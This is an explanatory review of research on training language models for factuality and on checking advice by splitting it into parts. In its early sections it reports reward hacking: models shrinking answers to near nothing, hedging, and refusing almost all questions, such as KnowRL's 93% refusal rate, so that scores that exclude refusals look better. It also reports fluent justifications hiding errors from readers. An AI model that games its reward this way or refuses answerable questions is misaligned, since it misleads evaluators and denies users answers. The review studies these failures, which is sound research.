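Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods for making models more factual, including FactAlign and the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the results on biographies, fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions. None of the methods significantly beat the original model overall.

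There were two exceptions, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FactGRPO raised F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342. FAITH, a method that trains on short answers to quiz-style questions, raised precision from 0.283 to 0.372, but only because its biographies had shrunk from an average of 274 words to 3. The recall term penalized these short biographies as intended, and their F1@20 was 0.036.

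According to Amatya and colleagues, the rewards favoured length, format or brevity more than factuality. FactGRPO's reward, for example, rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography.

When a score excludes refusals, a model can score higher while giving fewer correct answers. The published version of one method, KnowRL, declined to answer 93% of 500 short questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because refusals were left out of the calculation.

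KnowRL's reward could teach a model to refuse. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for a refusal. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. A run that followed the paper's full recipe kept refusals near 0.2%, so the reward doesn't always have this effect.

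Cheng and colleagues warn that measuring accuracy only on attempted questions "incentivizes hedging", by which they mean declining to answer. On their test of factual recall, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 scored higher on attempted questions, 64.3% to 58.2%. Excluding declined questions can therefore reverse a ranking, but these results don't show that either model learned to decline because of the metric.

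Unlike a softened claim, a refusal is obvious to the reader and suggests nothing false. KnowRL also rewards refusals explicitly, whereas a score like VeriScore rewards hedges only by leaving them out of the calculation.

The reproduction is limited evidence about the five methods because Amatya and colleagues used one fairly small model, trained it once per method and had a smaller training budget than the original researchers. For FactGRPO, they ran about a tenth of the published number of steps. Longer training might have produced larger gains or more evasion.

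### Do models learn to hedge?

A direct test would train one model on a score that drops hedged statements and another on a score that checks them, then compare the number of hedges, opinions and vague statements in their answers. A search found no such test. The incentive to be evasive is inferred from how the score is calculated, and there is no direct evidence that models respond to it.

Luo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. As a baseline for their own method, they trained the same five models with a reward based on VeriScore's precision, plus terms for detail and relevance. If the models had learned to soften their false claims, precision should have risen, but it changed by little more than two points in either direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, precision went from 62.9 to 63.0 while recall rose from 67.7 to 80.6, so the model gained by making more supported claims. The detail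 term encourages this, and a reward without it might have had a different effect.

When Chen and colleagues left that term out and rewarded precision alone, precision rose by 24.7 points and the number of supported facts also increased. But the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model. They suspect that some of the facts had become less relevant to the question, and they don't mention hedging. When they added a reward for relevance, the trained model won 54.4% of comparisons and kept nearly all of the precision gain. Even the reward for precision alone doesn't strongly favour saying less, because it divides the number of supported claims by T + 1. If two answers have equal precision, the one with more claims therefore gets a higher reward.

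The closest work on hedging itself concerns image captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe pictures and treats hedging as a common way to cheat the reward. The judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image, and counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite statement. A further penalty applies to phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B" once a caption has used up a small allowance, which grows with its length:

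new reward = reward × exp(−c × excess phrases)

If the constant c were 0.1, five phrases over the allowance would cut the reward by 39%. If the judge finds nothing to compare in a caption, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of full marks, so near-empty captions gain no advantage.

These safeguards show that the designers took the risk seriously, but they don't measure how often models hedge. *ClaimDiff-RL* measured a different kind of evasion, omission. When the judge gave each caption only an overall score, the trained model made fewer false statements but wrote much shorter captions and left out more of what was in the picture.

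The phrase penalty counts words, so a caption of a blurred photograph could lose marks for several reasonable uses of "possibly". The judge's rule is fairer to honest uncertainty because the judge checks the image to see whether the doubt was justified. A factuality score for text could apply the same rule if its extractor kept hedged claims.

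## Can checking by parts be extended to advice and judgement?

Claim-by-claim fact-checking is a simple case of factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can do hard thinking by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks. If this also works for judgement, a pipeline could split advice into pieces and check them instead of discarding the advice.

### Answering a hard question in pieces

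Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to a research project on machine-assisted reasoning, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question from an unfamiliar field of physics, which is too little time to learn the field. She could answer much harder questions if she could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that she sees its answer immediately. If each copy had 100 assistants of its own, she would have 10,100 helpers, and those assistants could have assistants too. Ought asks which tasks, if any, she still could not do.

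Breaking reasoning into small steps is central to the researcher Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment, in which a model learns to imitate the steps and people then scale it up by applying it repeatedly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer adds that people can supervise the steps directly instead of judging only the result. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* describes a strict version for language models, called factored decomposition, in which the model answers each sub-question in a new context.

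Factual claims are unusually well suited to checking by parts. Once an extractor has replaced pronouns with names, a verifier can check when a museum opened without reading the rest of the answer, and the verdict doesn't affect any other claim. Combining the verdicts only requires counting, because factual precision is the share of claims that passed and doesn't depend on whether a conclusion follows from them. Misjudging one claim in 20 moves the score by five points, whereas misjudging one premise of an argument may change the verdict on its conclusion.

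### What splitting leaves behind

Song and colleagues show where splitting fails with a sentence about Chuck Norris, according to which winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a leading martial artist. An extractor can separate the victory from the reputation, and a fact-checker could find evidence for each. But confirming both would not confirm the sentence, because it also claims that the victory strengthened his reputation.

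The word implies that his reputation was less secure before the victory, that it was more secure afterwards, and that the victory made the difference. The first two could become separate claims, although someone would have to decide what "secure" means. The third restates the original assertion, so it is no easier to check. A fact-checker could also ask, for example, whether writers who praised Norris mentioned the championship or whether his films mattered more. Each answer would make the link more or less plausible, but someone would still have to judge whether the answers together are enough to support it.

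The word "ensured" causes the same difficulty in Song and colleagues' example about Marshall, whose leadership supposedly ensured that a field manoeuvre in the Philippines went flawlessly. Other sentences are hard to split because their core is long. One says that medieval travellers and crusaders depended on established infrastructure for clean and consistent sources of water. Splitting it at each "and" gives four claims, each nearly as long as the original.

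### What advice depends on

Blair writes in *Judging Arguments* that recommendations are neither true nor false "but rather are sensible or ill-advised". Whether a recommendation is sensible depends partly on facts, but also on the person who receives it.

In an invented example, a homeowner asks whether to replace an old gas boiler with a heat pump, and a chatbot replies, "A heat pump costs £5,000 more than a new boiler and saves £400 a year. Get the heat pump." If both figures are right for this house, an owner who stays for 20 years will end up £3,000 better off, while one who moves after three years will have lost £3,800, leaving aside any effect on the price of the house. An owner who mainly wants to reduce emissions might accept that loss.

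| What the advice depends on | Question | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What does the heat pump cost and save? | A fact-checker |
| Situation | How long will the owner stay? | The owner |
| Aims | Does the owner want lower bills or lower emissions? | The owner |
| Trade-offs | How much is a cut in emissions worth? | The owner, who may not have decided |

A search could answer only the first question. The questions also depend on each other, since the length of stay matters much more to an owner who wants to save money than to one who would pay for lower emissions. This is a problem for factored cognition, which works best when the small tasks are independent.

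### Checking the facts beneath an opinion

The least ambitious way to extend checking is to check only the facts an opinion rests on, not the opinion itself. *PASS-FC* (2025), a fact-checking system, does this with nearly the same definitions of fact and opinion as AFaCTA. *InspireDebate* (2025) applies a similar method to debates, where a model marks each factual claim as true, false or unknown after a web search. If the search finds nothing, the model is prompted to rely on its existing knowledge, so a "true" label may have no other basis.

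Checking the facts in a claim does not always settle its main point. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which compares how reliably language models check claims in several languages, includes an example about the Brazilian politician João Doria. A speaker says that Doria would not have 60% disapproval in São Paulo if he had kept his promise to remain mayor. A fact-checker can look up the promise, his departure and the poll, but none of these shows what voters would have thought if he had stayed.

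Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues provide some evidence on how well checkers agree about opinions. They compared verdicts from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 800 claims from peer reviews. The models disagreed on 41.4% of the 444 factual claims and 38.2% of the 356 subjective ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A person settled the 320 disputes and rejected both models' verdicts in 26 of them.

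The models agreed no less on the opinions than on the facts, but agreement was poor for both. Agreement is also weak evidence that the verdicts on opinions were right. The researchers counted a claim as subjective if the paper under review could not settle it, so two models may have given matching verdicts only because they read the claim in the same way.

This method effectively lets the writer of an answer choose what gets checked. The heat pump answer would get full marks for its two figures, without any check on whether it considered how long the owner plans to stay.

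### Asking what a claim implies

Fact-checkers often ask questions that a claim doesn't raise directly. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) studied these questions using PolitiFact articles. One claim, from a Facebook post, was that Nancy Pelosi bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order "for all federal vehicles" to be electric. A literal question is whether she bought the stock that day. An implied question is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post suggests without saying.

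Eight freelance workers read the paragraph in which PolitiFact justified its rating of each claim, then wrote yes-or-no questions that the paragraph answered. They produced 6,555 questions for 1,200 claims, with two workers covering each claim. In a sample, claims averaged about two literal questions and one implied question. Most implied questions required knowledge of the subject or the political background. Others were about what the speaker was hinting at or whether a statistic supported the claim, such as whether the country with the most gun deaths also had the highest rate.

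The workers agreed fairly well on what to ask. On average, 18.4% of one worker's questions had no equivalent in the other's set. But both had read the same PolitiFact paragraph, so they agreed on which questions the fact-checker had answered. Two people who started from the claim alone might have chosen very different questions.

A language model given only the claim found 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it was also given PolitiFact's paragraph, it found 95% and 50%. The test included only about 40 implied questions, and the model, T5-3B, is very weak by current standards, so newer models may do much better. Still, the improvement with more context suggests that a system may need to research a subject before it can work out what to ask. For advice, only the user knows some of that context, so the system would have to ask for it.

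Chen and colleagues then tested whether the answers added up to PolitiFact's rating. They calculated the share of questions with the answer "yes":

v = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

The method divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bands, one for each rating from "pants on fire" to "true". An "unknown" answer counted as "no". Even when people supplied the answers, the method gave the right rating for only about 29% of claims. Always choosing the most common rating would have been right for 23%. On average, the method missed by about one rating. Removing irrelevant questions raised its accuracy to 45%.

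Part of the problem is that the formula cannot produce every rating from four questions. One claim, about how the stock market reacted when Barack Obama was elected, had two "yes" answers and two "no" answers. The formula rated it "half-true", but PolitiFact had rated it "barely true". That rating requires v to be at least one-third and less than one-half, and with four questions v can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

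More fundamentally, the formula gives every question the same weight. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could learn which questions matter most, but that model would then be making the judgement that splitting the claim into questions was supposed to simplify. The questions can still help a person make that judgement. People rated their usefulness in judging a claim at 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.88 for an earlier set written for the same claims.

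### Grading against a rubric

A rubric can score advice directly and give different weights to different criteria. For the heat pump question, an expert might award 2 points for the correct figures and 4 for explaining that the savings take 12.5 years to cover the extra cost, and subtract 2 for urging a purchase without considering how long the owner will stay. The chatbot's answer would score 0 out of 6. An answer that gave the figures, explained the 12.5 years and left the choice to the owner would score 6, although both answers would have perfect factual precision.

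The expert who writes the rubric chooses the weights, and one reasonable expert might subtract 1 point and another 4. A heating expert also can't tell from expertise alone how much this owner cares about emissions. A rubric therefore works best when the question describes the person's situation and aims, or when experts agree on what matters, as they may in an emergency.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades chatbots' answers about health against criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines disagreement among the benchmark's physicians. ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II are benchmarks for AI research reports. ResearchRubrics uses criteria written by experts, with negative weights for faults, and DeepResearch Bench II derives its criteria from experts' reports.

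In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark partly from these rubrics. Language models proposed criteria, and three people independently decided whether to keep, revise or remove each one. They were unanimous 93% of the time. This high agreement on the criteria doesn't show whether they would have agreed on a report's grades.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether existing rubrics detect changes in judgement. They had an AI system rewrite each of 40 reports three times, to make it better, worse or equally good. The rewrites changed the analysis, qualifications, synthesis and presentation but kept the factual material and the topics covered. People checked that each rewrite had the intended effect.

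The existing rubrics classified 43 of 119 rewrites correctly, or 36%, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 34%. Measuring factual precision would probably have done no better, because the rewrites kept the same facts. The rubrics were meant to score separate reports, and a small change in analysis may not affect any item on a fixed list. The result suggests that rubrics can miss differences in reasoning, but it doesn't show that they fail to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

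### Judging the whole response

CompareDR combines rubrics with direct comparison. A judge model first grades each report from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether it covers what the user requested. It then compares two reports using further guidelines, with access to the full text of both. None of the 776 criteria for grading individual reports concerns reasoning or synthesis, which the judge assesses only when comparing reports.

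When grading a single report, the judge can request at most one outside check per criterion, and only if the result could change the grade. The instructions rule out checking recommendations, organisation or openly hypothetical assumptions against outside sources. Recommendations still remain part of the assessment because the judge reads them with the rest of the report, whereas a factuality filter would remove them.

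A report on removing alcohol from wine described one technology but cited a study of a different one as evidence. After a check found this mistake, the report's grade for evidence fell from 4 to 3. A fact-checker could have found the same mistake, but the judge also had to decide how much it mattered.

The table compares this hybrid method with alternatives on two tests. The first measures how well each method matches a person's preferences within each of 80 pairs of reports, and the second is the test on rewritten reports. In the "direct" method, the judge reads both reports and chooses one without criteria written in advance. OpenRS writes new criteria for every pair.

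| Method | Matched preferences, of 80 | Correct on rewrites, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 69 | 77 |
| Direct | 67 | Not tested |
| OpenRS | 63 | Not tested |
| Existing rubrics | 51 | 43 |
| Hybrid's criteria, without comparison | Not tested | 49 |

Comparing reports seems to account for much of the gain on the rewrites. The methods in the first and last rows used the same judge model and covered the same criteria, but the judge recognised 32 of the 40 improvements when it could compare reports and 6 when it could not. All these results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same rewrites to choose each method's threshold for calling two reports equal.

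The hybrid chose the reviewer's favourite in 69 of the 73 pairs where the reviewer had one, and missed all seven ties. Its total of 69 was two more than direct judging's, a lead too small to show that the criteria helped. Removing the results of outside checks left the total unchanged, although some individual grades changed.

A single reviewer from the project team chose all 80 preferences, so it is impossible to tell how often two people would agree, or whether the hybrid matches good judgement in general or this reviewer's taste. The choice of judge model also matters. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.5 reversed its preference in 6% of cases when the reports appeared in the opposite order, compared with 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

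Judging the whole response still leaves the problem of choosing weights. CompareDR's total score weights responsiveness and evidence at 30% each, and insight and readability at 20% each. Someone who wanted sound advice and didn't mind clumsy writing might reasonably choose different weights.

### Does a justification help readers judge an answer?

Anyone who judges a whole response may be influenced by how convincing it sounds. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 fairly difficult mathematics problems, some with the model's justification and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The justifications didn't help, but they may have done no harm either, because each student judged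 eight answers of each kind and the gap is only about four judgements out of 152.

For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers and a measure called balanced verifiability. They divided answers into four groups according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the justification. They then averaged the readers' accuracy with the justification across the groups:

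balanced verifiability = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) / 4

A₁ to A₄ are the accuracies in the four groups. A reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will score only 0.5 on this measure, because the two groups of wrong answers count as much as the two groups of right ones.

More accurate models tended to score lower. For one small model, training on preferences between answers also made errors harder to catch. Readers who had accepted a wrong arithmetic answer without a justification rejected it after reading one in 72% of cases before the training and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing hides the signs of a mistake.

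Fact-checking the justifications raised balanced verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086, from starting values of 0.625 to 0.685. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the separate claims in answers to factual questions, and another model rewrote each justification with warnings beside the doubtful claims. Changing only the style had no consistent benefit. The checker was a strong model that probably knew many of the answers, so its warnings may sometimes have revealed them.

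This result favours checking the parts and then letting a reader judge the whole. But the questions had correct answers, so Zhu and colleagues could tell whether the reader was right. In the heat pump example, a warning beside a wrong price would help the owner, but the recommendation itself has no known correct answer to check it against.

### More pieces or a fuller reading?

Supporters of factored cognition can argue that these methods split judgement too crudely. Ought (2020) tried a more careful version on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Other participants then judged single steps without seeing the review or the other steps. A claim passed only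 if every step passed.

Participants had no useful prior beliefs about the claims. When they had to guess without evidence, they were right about 20 of 51. With the most detailed arguments, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. The 69% figure depends on cut-offs that Ought chose after seeing the results, and other settings gave between 55% and 67%.

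Judges often gave very different probabilities for the same step. Requiring every step to pass makes this worse, because a judge who wrongly doubts one step will reject a sound argument.

Judges also missed gaps between the pieces of a claim. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its pieces established that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, and no single piece made that clear.

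Ought expected larger arguments to handle such subtleties, and some later evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues' model found many more implied questions when it had more context, and current models can write and answer far more questions than the volunteers in 2020 could. Better splitting might also include the owner's plans and aims, which the simplest methods leave out.

The opposing view is that some judgements depend on the whole text and can't be made from its parts. Ought's own example is a paragraph about a film in which a woman named Ruth endures a racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke and a stranger who spoils her book. Readers can't tell much about the film's quality from any one sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. A larger argument could include the claim "this paragraph is positive", but somebody would have to read the whole paragraph to check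 that claim.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether short answers can give the final judge everything they need. For the heat pump, they probably can, because a few figures and the owner's stated priorities would cover most of what matters. Advice about whether to leave a marriage seems much harder to split into parts, since the importance of one quarrel may depend on years of others. For that kind of advice, it is better to check the facts separately and give the results to someone who reads the whole account.
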